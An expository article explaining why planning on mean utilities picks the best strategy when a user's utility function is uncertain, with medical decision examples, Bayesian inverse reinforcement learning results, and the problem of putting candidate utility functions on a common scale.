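# Choosing actions for a user whose utility function is uncertain by planning on mean utilities

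## Deciding for someone whose preferences are only partly known

Doctors, financial advisers and computer programs often have to choose, or recommend a choice, for someone else. The standard method in decision theory, the study of how to choose well when results are uncertain, is to estimate how likely each result is, measure how much the person values it, and pick the plan with the highest average value. This method needs the person's values as numbers, which an adviser seldom has. But the adviser may know, for instance, how earlier patients valued the same results, and can turn that knowledge into a probability distribution over the values this person might hold.

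An adviser who will learn nothing more about the person before the last choice can find the best plan by giving each result its average value under the distribution, then solving the problem as if those averages were the person's true values. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) of Stanford University built an algorithm for medical advice on this rule, which they described as already well known.

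### Outcomes and expected utility

An *outcome* is a complete description of how things may turn out, including everything the person cares about. In the prenatal testing problem that Chajewska, Koller and Parr used, one outcome is a first-trimester test, a normal result and the birth of a healthy baby. Another is a second-trimester test, a miscarriage caused by the test, and an inability to conceive later. The description includes the test because women mind the test itself, whatever the result.

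A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, in such a way that the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected number. To get the expected utility of a plan *s*, multiply the utility of each outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome under the plan, and add up the products:

EU(*s*) = Σ P(*o* | *s*) · U(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*.

The probabilities P come from medical or other statistics, adjusted for what the adviser knows about the case. A mother's age, for example, changes the probability of Down's syndrome. The utilities U can come only from the person.

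A ranking of outcomes from worst to best is not enough to calculate this sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives an example. One gamble offers even chances of prizes numbered 2 and 4, so its average is 3. Another offers even chances of prizes numbered 0 and 5, so its average is 2.5. Renumbering the top prize from 5 to 10 keeps the four prizes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, above the first's. The numbers therefore have to reflect how strongly the person prefers one outcome to another. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few conditions, including that the person can compare any two gambles and has no circular preferences. The zero point and unit of the scale can be chosen freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

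### Strategies, decision trees and expectimax

Many decisions come in a series, with new information arriving in between. A *strategy* is a plan that specifies what to do at every decision point, given what the person has observed by then. Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues (1998; online 2013), in *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem*, give an example of a strategy that uses two prenatal tests, chorionic villus sampling (CVS), which doctors can do early in pregnancy, and amniocentesis, which comes later. The woman has CVS first. If the result is negative, she has no more tests. Otherwise she also has amniocentesis, continues the pregnancy if that result is negative, and ends it if not. Most women who adopted this strategy would never reach its last step, but that step still affects the strategy's expected utility.

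A *decision tree* is a diagram of such a problem. Casali, Licitra and colleagues (2026) draw decision trees for cancer patients in *Medical decision analysis for personalized oncology at the patient bedside*. A square marks a decision node, with one branch for each option open to the doctor and patient. A circle marks a chance node, with one branch for each event that might follow, and the probabilities on its branches add up to 1. Every path ends at a leaf, which shows the utility of that outcome.

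Expectimax solves the tree by working from the leaves back to the root. At a chance node, it averages the values of the branches, weighted by their probabilities. In Hajishirzi's lecture slides, *Expectimax*, a chance node has branches with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 and values 8, 24 and −12, so its value is 4 + 8 − 2 = 10. At a decision node, the procedure takes the highest branch value and records that branch. The value at the root is the expected utility of the best strategy, and the recorded branches are the choices that strategy makes.

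An invented example uses both operations. A doctor finds a lump that is malignant with probability 0.2. Removing it leaves a scar, and this patient gives that result a utility of 0.9 whether or not the lump was malignant. Leaving it alone has utility 1 if the lump is benign and 0.2 if it is malignant. The doctor can first order a scan that is always accurate, but its discomfort lowers every utility by 0.01.

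- After a benign scan, leaving the lump is worth 0.99 and removing it 0.89, so the patient should leave it.
- After a malignant scan, leaving it is worth 0.19 and removing it 0.89, so the patient should have it out.
- The scan as a whole is worth 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.89 = 0.97.
- Without a scan, removing the lump is worth 0.9 and leaving it 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, so the better of the two is worth 0.9.

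At the root, 0.97 is higher than 0.9, so the best strategy is to scan and then remove the lump only if it is malignant. Even this small problem has six strategies: two without the scan, and four ways of responding to its two possible results. The number of strategies grows exponentially with the size of the tree, but expectimax avoids listing them because it evaluates each node once.

The analysis so far takes the utilities at the leaves of the tree as given. A patient who cared far more about the scar, or about the scan, might get different advice from the same tree. In the prenatal model, Chajewska, Koller and Parr found that the best choice of tests depended considerably on the woman's utilities, especially on how she felt about miscarriage and the risk of having a child with Down's syndrome.

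### Measuring a utility with the standard gamble

The classic way to measure a person's utilities starts from two *anchors*, assigning utility 1 to the best outcome in the problem and 0 to the worst. In a *standard gamble*, an interviewer then asks the person to choose between having some intermediate outcome for sure and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst with probability 1 − *p*. Most people take the gamble when *p* is high and refuse it when *p* is low. At some *p* in between, the person has no preference. The gamble's expected utility is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, so the utility of the sure outcome must also be *p*.

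Casali and colleagues describe a patient who faces a cure with lasting side effects. If the patient would accept a risk of death of up to 10 percent to avoid the side effects, the cure with side effects has a utility of 0.9 for that patient. For someone who would accept a risk of up to 40 percent, the utility is 0.6.

Finding the indifference point takes several questions per outcome. Interviewers most commonly lower *p* in small steps until the answer changes, but they may instead halve the remaining interval each time or alternate between high and low values. Chajewska, Koller and Parr cite research in which the final number depended on the sequence used. They also observe that people make most of their errors near their indifference point, which makes the point hard to locate accurately.

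The anchors also need care. In the prenatal study, the best outcome was a healthy pregnancy and a healthy baby, known throughout to be free of disease, and the worst was the death of the pregnant woman. Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues explain that analysts commonly include the decision maker's own death because they presume it is equally bad for everyone. That presumption is harmless for a single patient, but it matters when an adviser averages over several possible utility functions, because the average depends on how each one is scaled.

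### Why advisers cannot simply ask for everything

Probabilities, once measured, can be reused for many patients, but utilities differ from one patient to the next, so each patient needs a new interview, which can be very long. In the prenatal problem, five features describe an outcome: the type of test, the health of the fetus, any loss of the pregnancy, what the woman knows about the fetus, and whether she later has another successful pregnancy. Each feature has two or three values, which gives 108 possible outcomes. Chajewska and Koller (2000; online 2013), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, cut these to 66 by simplifying and by dropping very unlikely cases. They also report that interviewers in this field covered about ten outcomes an hour. At that rate, 66 outcomes take more than six and a half hours and all 108 take nearly eleven.

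Few patients would sit through that. Practitioners told Chajewska and Koller that inconsistent answers become much more likely after the first few questions, as people tire. A significant share of people still contradict themselves after training. Different interview methods also give very different numbers for the same person. The prenatal study used both the standard gamble and a visual scale on which women marked how good or bad an outcome would be, and the two sets of answers differed so much that Chajewska and Koller analysed them as separate databases. Only 51 of the 70 women completed the whole interview, even though it covered just 22 outcomes.

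Clinicians have often avoided this difficulty by using one utility function for everybody. Chajewska, Koller and Parr attribute the recommendation that all women over 35 have prenatal tests to this practice, and they think such advice rarely suits everyone it covers. A less crude shortcut splits the utility function into parts, such as the test and the health of the child, scores each part separately and adds the scores. This takes far fewer questions, but the parts have to be independent. In the prenatal problem they are not, because the value of a future pregnancy depends on whether the woman has miscarried. Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues note that most women would like to conceive again after a miscarriage, but that nobody can assume this of a woman who has not had one.

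A 1998 proposal was to sort earlier patients' utility functions into a few groups, assign each new patient to a group using easy yes-or-no questions, and advise her as though she had the group's typical utility function. This requires much less interviewing, but it ignores the remaining uncertainty about her preferences because it uses a single function in place of all those she might have.

### Treating a utility as a random variable

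The adviser can instead represent this doubt by treating the person's utility for each outcome as a *random variable*, a quantity with a probability for each value or range of values it may take. With the anchors at 0 and 1, every other outcome has an unknown utility between them. The adviser uses a joint distribution over these utilities because a woman who gives a low utility to one outcome involving miscarriage will probably give low utilities to other such outcomes.

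When a person's utility function is called "random", the distribution describes what the adviser knows about her preferences, and each answer she gives can narrow it. She may know perfectly well what she wants. The word does not imply that her tastes waver or that she decides by tossing a coin.

Medical analysts already use random utilities for the more modest purpose of checking how stable their advice is. In one kind of sensitivity analysis described by Casali and colleagues, software solves the decision tree many times, drawing probabilities and utilities at random from plausible ranges, and counts how often each treatment comes out best. If one treatment wins in 70 percent of the runs, the doctor can be about 70 percent confident in it. This check is useful, but it ignores the size of the wins. A treatment might be slightly better than the alternative in 70 percent of the runs and much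 worse in the rest.

The idea that a utility function could itself be uncertain goes back at least to the 1970s, when the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot introduced *adaptive utility* to describe people who are unsure of their own tastes and learn them from experience. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, gives the example of a shopper who has eaten plenty of apples but never a banana. She can look at the banana, smell it and ask her friends about it, but she has to buy it before she can taste it. On Cyert and DeGroot's approach, she assigns probabilities to the different tastes she may turn out to have, then updates them by Bayes' theorem after eating a banana. Houlding accepts this as a theory of how to choose, but doubts their view that changing fashions are a sign of buyers discovering their preferences. He thinks it more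 likely that the preferences themselves change.

In medicine, researchers began to model the adviser's uncertainty about a patient's utilities rather than the patient's own. Holly Jimison and three colleagues suggested in 1992 that programs that explain medical decisions should explicitly represent uncertainty about the important utilities. Jimison's *A Representation of Uncertainty to Aid Insight into Decision Models* (online 2013) describes such a program for patients with angina, chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart muscle. Every probability and utility in the program has a distribution. The distributions initially describe all patients with anginal symptoms, and the program then tailors them to the individual patient. They also provide a measure of how much each variable matters, which helps doctor and patient understand the basis for a recommendation.

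Jimison used the distributions mainly for explanation, but Chajewska, Koller and Parr used them to choose the strategy. Their algorithm starts with a distribution learned from earlier patients, computes the best strategy under it, and estimates how much the patient stands to lose, on average, because her true utilities are still unknown. If that loss is small enough, the algorithm stops and recommends the strategy. If not, it chooses a question to ask her, updates the distribution based on her answer, and computes the best strategy again. They tested it on the utility functions of the 51 women from the prenatal study.

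### Medicine or surgery

A much smaller problem is enough to follow the reasoning in detail. A user is ill and can take a medicine or have an operation. The medicine works but is certain to leave a side effect. Surgery restores full health with probability 0.7 and leads to the worst outcome with probability 0.3. Full health and the worst outcome are the anchors, so their utilities are 1 and 0. The adviser does not know how much the user would mind the side effect, and considers two utility functions equally likely:

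| Outcome | Utility if the user minds the side effect a lot (probability 0.5) | Utility if the user minds it little (probability 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Full health | 1 | 1 |
| Side effect | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Worst outcome | 0 | 0 |

In a standard gamble, a user of the first kind would accept up to a 70 percent risk of the worst outcome to get rid of the side effect, while a user of the second kind would accept at most 10 percent. The tree has one decision node, with a branch for each treatment. The medicine branch leads straight to a leaf, and the surgery branch leads to a chance node with two leaves. The adviser has to choose before being able to ask the user anything.

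## Why average utilities are enough to pick the best strategy

The adviser can score each treatment under both utility functions and average the results. The medicine is worth 0.3 to a user who minds the side effect a lot and 0.9 to one who minds it little, so its average utility is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6. Surgery is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 to either user, so its average is higher and the adviser should recommend it.

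A quicker method gives the same answer. The adviser writes the side effect's mean utility, 0.6, at the medicine leaf as if it were the user's true utility, then solves the tree by expectimax. Medicine again has an expected utility of 0.6 and surgery 0.7. This method follows the *mean-utility rule*, which is to choose the strategy with the highest expected utility when every outcome is assigned its mean utility. The rule saves almost no work in a problem this small, but it works just as well with hundreds of outcomes and a long series of decisions, provided that three conditions hold.

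### The derivation

Suppose the user has one of *n* utility functions, U₁ to Uₙ, and the adviser gives them probabilities q₁ to qₙ. Under the *k*-th function, strategy *s* has the expected utility

EUₖ(*s*) = Σₒ P(*o* | *s*) · Uₖ(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*.

The adviser does not know which function is the right one. Treating that doubt like any other uncertainty means scoring the strategy by the average of these values, weighted by the probabilities. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier named this average *expected expected utility*:

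EEU(*s*) = Σₖ qₖ · EUₖ(*s*) = Σₖ Σₒ qₖ · P(*o* | *s*) · Uₖ(*o*).

The order of addition makes no difference to a sum, so the adviser can take one outcome at a time and add over the utility functions first. The probability P(*o* | *s*) is the same for every *k* and can move out in front:

EEU(*s*) = Σₒ P(*o* | *s*) · [Σₖ qₖ · Uₖ(*o*)].

The bracketed term is the mean utility of outcome *o*, so the whole line is the usual formula for expected utility, with mean utilities in place of the user's own. Both methods give every strategy the same score, so they share the same best strategy, which expectimax finds.

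With a continuous range of utility functions, the sum over *k* becomes an integral. The reordering is still valid because all the utilities lie between 0 and 1. Chajewska and colleagues state the result in this form and apply it to an *influence diagram*, a compact drawing of a decision problem that a program can expand into a decision tree.

The program has to solve the problem only once, however many utility functions the user might have. It can also reuse the mean utilities, because they don't depend on the strategy or the probabilities of events. In the prenatal problem, Chajewska and colleagues assumed that women's utilities do not change with age, so one set of mean utilities is the starting point for women of every age, and only the probabilities in the tree have to change.

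### Variance and correlation

The last formula uses only the mean of each utility. The medicine scores 0.6 whether the adviser is certain that the side effect has utility 0.6 or thinks it may be 0.3 or 0.9. The wider distribution makes it less certain how well this user will do, but it does not change which treatment is better on average.

Correlations between utilities don't affect a strategy's average expected utility either. Suppose a drug causes either nausea or insomnia, with equal probability, and a user's utility for each is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. If users who hate one also hate the other, the drug's expected utility is 0.2 for half of them and 0.8 for the rest. If each user hates one and tolerates the other, it is 0.5 for everyone. The average across users is 0.5 in both cases.

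Planning on mean utilities greatly reduces what the adviser has to know. The prenatal problem has 108 outcomes, which form 5,778 pairs whose utilities could be correlated. To choose a strategy once, the adviser needs only the mean utility of each outcome. Correlations become useful when the adviser can ask the user questions, because an answer about one outcome then changes the means of others.

### The conditions

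All the utility functions must be on a common scale. If one ran from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100, the second would dominate the average for reasons unrelated to the user's preferences. In the example, the anchors put both functions on the same scale.

The outcome probabilities must also not depend on which utility function is true. Otherwise P(*o* | *s*) would vary with *k*, and we could not move it outside the bracket. This condition would fail if people who dread a side effect were also more likely to suffer it.

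Finally, the adviser must learn nothing more about the user's preferences before the last decision. A strategy that responds to such information leads different users to different outcomes, so the probabilities would again depend on *k*.

### Adding a blood test

A strategy may, however, respond freely to news about the illness. Suppose a harmless, free blood test can show how well this patient would tolerate surgery. With equal probability, the result puts the chance of success at 0.9 or at 0.5, which average to the original 0.7. The result gives no information about how much the user minds the side effect, so the side effect's mean utility remains 0.6 either way.

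Expectimax starts with the choices that follow the test. After a good result, surgery is worth 0.9 and medicine 0.6, so the adviser should recommend surgery. After a bad result, surgery is worth 0.5 and medicine 0.6, so the adviser should recommend medicine. Testing first is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75, which is more than the 0.7 from surgery without a test.

To check this, the adviser can score all four ways of responding to the test under each of the original utility functions:

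| Strategy after the test | User minds the side effect a lot (0.3) | User minds it little (0.9) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery if good, medicine if bad | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Surgery either way | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Medicine either way | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Medicine if good, surgery if bad | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 |

The first strategy gives an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 to a user who minds the side effect a lot, and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9 to a user who minds it little. The average is 0.75, the same value expectimax gives.

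The strategy that is best on average is not the best for every user. A user who minds the side effect a lot would get an expected utility of 0.7 from having surgery whatever the test showed, but only 0.6 from this strategy. The adviser accepts that risk because the strategy gives the other kind of user 0.2 more than surgery would.

The adviser must average the utilities before solving the tree. Solving it separately for each utility function gives a best value of 0.7 for the first user and 0.9 for the second, which average 0.8. No strategy in the table achieves 0.8, because the adviser would need to know which user it was advising. The order of averaging doesn't matter for the sums at chance nodes, but at decision nodes, taking the maximum before averaging generally gives a higher value than averaging first.

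### Planning on the most probable utility function

Planning on the user's most probable utility function, instead of on mean utilities, can lead to a worse strategy on average. In the problem without the blood test, suppose now that the side effect has utility 0.9 with probability 0.6 and utility 0.3 with probability 0.4. The most probable function makes medicine worth 0.9 and surgery 0.7, so planning on it leads to medicine. But the mean utility of the side effect is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. Medicine is therefore worth 0.66 on average, less than the 0.70 for surgery.

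Planning with only the most probable utility function leads to the wrong choice because it ignores how much the user loses if that function is wrong. Choosing medicine over surgery gains 0.2 for a user who minds the side effect little and loses 0.4 for one who minds it a lot. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the expected gain is 0.12 and the expected loss is 0.16, so surgery is better on average. Medicine is better only when the probability that the user minds the side effect little exceeds two thirds, but an adviser using the most probable function would switch to medicine at one half.

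Other shortcuts fail on the same numbers. The median utility of the side effect is 0.9, so planning on medians also selects medicine. So does choosing the treatment that is better for more users, since medicine is better for 60 percent of them. The 1998 proposal to use the typical utilities of a patient's group carries a similar risk.

### Markov decision processes

Decision trees suit problems with a fixed last step. Many problems in robotics and machine learning have no such step, and researchers usually describe them as *Markov decision processes*. At each step, the decision maker is in some *state* and chooses an action. The state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A *reward function* gives each state a number. A *policy* specifies an action for every state, much as a strategy does for every decision point. The value of a policy is the expected sum of future rewards,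 with a reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1.

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program tries to work out an unknown reward function by watching an expert act. The expert's actions rarely identify a single function, since many reward functions can explain the same behavior. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore kept a probability distribution over reward functions. They proved that, given this distribution, the program should follow the policy that is optimal for the mean reward function.

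Their proof starts from the fact that the value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever state comes next. Put the values of all states under policy π into a list V, put the rewards into a list R, and let T be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under π. Then

V = R + γTV, and so V = (I − γT)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. Each row of (I − γT)⁻¹ gives the expected number of visits to every state from one starting point, counting later visits for less. The value of a policy is therefore the sum, over all states, of expected discounted visits times reward. The visits depend on the policy and on how the world works, but not on the rewards. They take the place of the outcome probabilities in the earlier derivation, while rewards take the place of utilities, and the average passes through the sum in the same way.

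Ramachandran and Amir expressed the result in terms of loss, the difference between the value of the best policy for the true rewards and the value of the policy followed. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) calls this the expected value difference. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) averages this difference over the possible reward functions and calls the result Bayesian regret. Minimizing the average loss is the same as maximizing the average value, because the value of the best policy for each reward function does not depend on which policy the program follows.

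A program has a loss at every possible starting state, and Ramachandran and Amir combined these losses with a *p*-norm, one of a family of formulas that ranges from the plain sum to the largest single loss. They stated their theorem for the whole family, but their proof works only for the plain sum. Keeping the largest loss small would require knowing whether losses at different states tend to occur under the same reward functions, and the mean rewards do not contain that information.

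In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) also prove the result for problems with infinitely many states, such as controlling a robot arm. They require the total reward to be bounded so that they can average over reward functions and possible futures in either order. They needed the result because their system learns to predict mean rewards by regression.

In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) use this argument to carry an expert's behavior over to a new environment, possibly with a limit on costs. They average over reward functions that fit the expert's demonstrations and plan on the average, which they call the centroid. The argument still holds with a cost limit, because every policy keeps its score and the program chooses among the policies within the limit. They compare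 this approach with picking any reward function that fits, which often fails in the new environment, and with guarding against the worst one, which is generally hard to compute.

### When the mean contradicts the expert

Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that the optimal policy for the mean reward may contradict the demonstrations used to infer that reward. The mean includes reward functions under which the expert's actions would have been mistakes, and these can pull it away from any reward function that explains what the expert did. Choi and Kim recommend using the most probable reward function instead, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

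The example has five states in a row, with a true reward of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. The other returns to the left end. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy always tries to move right. The program received the three middle rewards and an expert's demonstration of the best action in every state, and inferred the rewards at the two ends. The optimal policy for the mean reward stayed at the left end once there, whereas the expert tried to move right. The most probable reward function gave the correct action in every state.

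Choi and Kim point out that this happened even though they had centered the prior, the distribution before any demonstrations, on the true rewards. They used bell curves centered on 0.1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1, but restricted the rewards to values between 0 and 1. Cutting off such wide curves at those limits moves their means to about 0.47 and 0.54. Assuming that a move past either end leaves the decision maker in place, staying at the left end is better whenever its reward is more than about a quarter of the reward at the right end. The prior therefore strongly favored staying there, and a few demonstrations from an expert who might have been making mistakes were too weak to overcome it.

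A policy meant to minimize expected loss isn't defective just because it disagrees with the demonstrations. When the model of the expert allows for mistakes, other evidence about the rewards can outweigh a demonstrated action. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) note in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a program that plans on the mean reward can outperform the expert once it knows enough, because their model always gives the expert some probability of choosing a worse action. A policy can also do badly under one possible true reward function without refuting a claim about its average performance.

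If the program instead assigns zero probability to the expert making a mistake, the conflict cannot arise. Choi and Kim show that the reward functions that make a given policy optimal are exactly those satisfying a set of linear inequalities. Any average of reward functions that satisfy these inequalities also satisfies them. So if every reward function still under consideration makes the expert's policy optimal, the mean reward function does too.

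Choi and Kim's experiments are stronger evidence against using the mean. On simulated grids, with the same prior and the same model of the expert, the most probable reward function led to a smaller loss than the mean in seven of the eight comparisons, in one case 0.13 against 1.38. In a simulated car race, the policy based on the mean took about 33 steps to reach the goal, the policy based on the most probable function about 25, and the expert about 20.

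The theorem guarantees the lowest average loss only for the exact mean of a correct distribution. In four of the grid comparisons the program had the true prior, and the most probable function still did better in all four, so a wrong prior cannot explain those results. The remaining possible explanations are a wrong model of the expert, errors in estimating the mean, and chance, since each figure averages only ten sets of demonstrations. The first two are plausible because the program allowed for mistakes by an expert that in fact followed an optimal policy, and because its sampling method for estimating the mean took much longer to settle than the search for the most probable function. The experiments are a good reason to check the distribution and the sampling, but they do not show that planning on an accurate mean is wrong.

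Ramachandran and Amir tested imperfect experts, including one whose training they stopped before it found the best policy. Across random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, planning on the mean gave substantially smaller losses than an earlier algorithm by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. That algorithm is equivalent to choosing the most probable reward function under one particular prior, if the expert is optimal and its policy is fully known. But the two methods used different priors, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of using the mean instead of the most probable function.

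Choi and Kim's objection is stronger when the goal is to describe the expert. Oh and Iyengar (2019) repeat it in *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where a program learns what someone normally does and flags departures from it. A reward function that doesn't reproduce the person's normal behavior is a poor basis for detecting unusual behavior. An adviser, however, may have good reason to recommend something the user would not have chosen alone.

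## Putting the candidate utility functions on one scale

The proof that mean utilities are enough to pick a strategy assumed that the candidate utility functions were on a common scale. A person's preferences do not determine that scale, because the zero point and unit of each function can be chosen freely. This choice doesn't matter if the adviser knows the user's utility function, but it can change the recommendation when the adviser averages over several candidates.

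### Stretching and shifting one candidate

Suppose the adviser must give the user either x or y. Hypothesis 1 has probability 0.6 and assigns utility 1 to x and 0 to y. Hypothesis 2 has probability 0.4 and assigns utility 0 to x and 1 to y. The last two rows of the table double the utilities under hypothesis 2.

| | Hypothesis 1 (0.6) | Hypothesis 2 (0.4) | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
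| y | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| x, hypothesis 2 doubled | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| y, hypothesis 2 doubled | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |

The adviser should recommend x based on the first two rows and y based on the last two, even though both versions of hypothesis 2 describe a user with the same preferences and the probabilities are the same throughout. The recommendation changes once the multiplier passes 1.5.

Adding a constant to one candidate does not cause this problem. If the adviser adds 10 to both utilities under hypothesis 2, the means become 4.6 for x and 4.4 for y, and x still leads by 0.2. In general, adding *c* to a candidate with probability *q* adds *qc* to the mean utility of every outcome. The outcome probabilities under any strategy sum to 1, so every strategy's score rises by *qc* and the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change, however, if the choice could affect which hypothesis is true, as with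 a treatment that alters the patient's tastes. Adding 10 under hypothesis 2 would then favor strategies that make hypothesis 2 more likely.

Scaling up a candidate utility function has the same effect on the choice as making it more probable. If the adviser multiplies candidate *k* by *aₖ*, a strategy's score becomes Σ *qₖaₖ* · EUₖ(*s*), in which the probability and the multiplier appear only as a product. Doubling the utilities under hypothesis 2 therefore leads to the same choice as changing the probabilities from 0.6 and 0.4 to 3/7 and 4/7. *State-Dependent Utilities* describes the same ambiguity in an agent's own preferences. If one set of probabilities and utilities represents them, so do many others, in which the utilities are scaled and shifted differently in each state and the probabilities change to compensate.

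A scaling mistake thus acts like a mistaken prior, and evidence about the user can overcome it. Suppose the adviser has wrongly doubled hypothesis 2, and the user then gives an answer that is four times as likely under hypothesis 1. The ratio of the products changes from 0.6 to 0.8 before the answer to 2.4 to 0.8 after it, so the adviser prefers x again. With little evidence, however, the mistake can determine which action the adviser chooses.

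The choice of scale still matters if the adviser doesn't use probabilities. A common alternative is *minimax regret*, which selects the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty* (Hines, 2011) uses this rule when the adviser knows only upper and lower limits on each utility. In the original example, x and y each have a largest shortfall of 1. After the doubling, x's largest shortfall is 2, so the rule selects y.

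### The case for shared anchors

In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier (2002) restricted utilities to the range from 0 to 1 "for convenience" and averaged over them. He acknowledged in a footnote that the average makes sense only under certain "calibration assumptions", and suggested that readers worried about this could treat the utilities as expected sums of money. In *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, Boutilier (2003) pointed out that decisions based on the average are sensitive to how each utility function is represented. He used the basic axioms of decision theory to examine when such decisions are sensible, and considered what the conditions imply for questioning users.

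Those axioms offer an argument for measuring every candidate against the same two anchors. It takes four steps.

1. Choose a best and a worst outcome that are best and worst under every candidate.
2. Under candidate *k*, the user is indifferent between outcome *o* and a gamble that gives the best outcome with some probability *pₖ(o)* and the worst otherwise. Replace *o* with that gamble.
3. After every replacement, a strategy can end only in the best or the worst outcome. Under candidate *k*, its probability of ending in the best is Σ P(*o* | *s*) · *pₖ(o)*.
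4. Average these probabilities over the candidates. The result is the overall probability of the best outcome, and it equals the strategy's expected expected utility when the anchors are set at 1 and 0.

In the choice between medicine and surgery, medicine's score of 0.6 now means a 60 percent chance of full health, averaged over the two kinds of user, and surgery's score means a 70 percent chance. Every candidate utility function ranks full health above the worst outcome, so a higher chance of full health looks like an indisputable improvement.

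The argument is weaker than it looks because the chances belong to different hypothetical users. Medicine gives a better chance than surgery if the user minds the side effect little, but a worse one if the user minds it a lot. To add the chances for these two users, the adviser has to assume that moving from the worst outcome to full health matters equally to both. If *Gₖ* is how much that move matters under candidate *k*, the score the adviser wants is, apart from a constant, Σ *qₖGₖ* · *pₖ(s)*, where *pₖ(s)* is the strategy's chance of the best outcome from step 3. Setting the anchors at 1 and 0 makes every *Gₖ* equal to 1.

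A standard gamble cannot test this assumption because it measures the side effect only relative to the gap between the anchors. A user who accepts only a small risk of death to avoid a side effect may find the side effect mild or may find dying especially bad. The next table lists the losses from full health under each explanation.

| | Loss to a user with utility 0.3 for the side effect | Loss to a user with utility 0.9 | Average loss |
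|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome equally bad for both: medicine | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Worst outcome equally bad for both: surgery | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Side effect equally bad for both: medicine | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Side effect equally bad for both: surgery | 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

In the lower half, the user who will accept only a 10 percent risk considers the worst outcome seven times as bad as the other user does, so a 30 percent chance of it lowers their expected utility by 0.3 × 7 = 2.1. Medicine is now better on average, although both users would answer every standard gamble as before.

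Compared with surgery, medicine raises the chance by 0.2 for the user who minds little and lowers it by 0.4 for the other user. If the two users are equally likely, medicine becomes the better choice when the gap between the anchors matters more than twice as much to the user who minds little. If the adviser finds a factor of two implausible, they can still recommend surgery. Otherwise, they need other evidence about how much the anchors matter, which more standard gambles of the same kind will not provide.

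Good anchors are therefore outcomes whose difference in value should vary little across candidates. Medical studies included the decision maker's own death for this reason, but the assumption that its relative value varies little is more plausible for some groups of patients than for others. A parent of young children may have more to lose by dying than someone already near the end of life.

The argument also needs anchors that all the candidates rank the same way. In the example with x and y, x is the best outcome under hypothesis 1 and the worst under hypothesis 2. Both functions run from 0 to 1, but the 1 refers to a different outcome in each. The mean is therefore the probability of giving the user their favorite outcome, which doesn't measure how much the user cares about getting it. An adviser has to bring in outcomes from outside the problem, such as sums of money, or use some statistical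 feature of each function as its unit.

### Range, variance and money

Philosophers face the same problem when they ask how to act while unsure which moral theory is correct. Two theories may disagree about an action, with no obvious way to tell whether the stakes are higher under one than the other. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, argue for rescaling the theories so that their values all have the same variance. They think this comes closest to giving each theory, or each person in a group, an equal say. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* compares variance with four other statistical units, including the range from the lowest value to the highest.

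These methods can disagree even in a simple problem. A travel agent has to book one of ten equally priced hotels for a client who cannot be reached. With probability 0.4, the client cares only about having a pool, and only the Grand has one. With probability 0.6, the client cares only about being on the beach, and five of the other hotels are on it. Under each hypothesis, hotels with the desired feature start with utility 1 and the rest with 0. For the money scale, suppose the client would pay $30 extra for the pool under the first hypothesis, or $40 extra for the beach under the second.

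| What counts as one unit | Score of the Grand | Score of a beach hotel | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst hotel (range) | 0.40 | 0.60 | Beach |
| Standard deviation across hotels (variance) | 1.33 | 1.20 | Grand |
| Average gap between two hotels (mean difference) | 2.00 | 1.08 | Grand |
| Gap between best and average hotel (mean-max) | 0.44 | 1.20 | Beach |
| Gap between average and worst hotel (min-mean) | 4.00 | 1.20 | Grand |
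| One dollar | 12 | 24 | Beach |

The scores are comparable only within a row. Variance normalization divides each preference by its standard deviation, which is 0.3 for the pool preference, because only one hotel in ten satisfies it, and 0.5 for the beach preference. This stretches the pool preference more, so the Grand scores 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 and a beach hotel scores 0.6/0.5 = 1.20.

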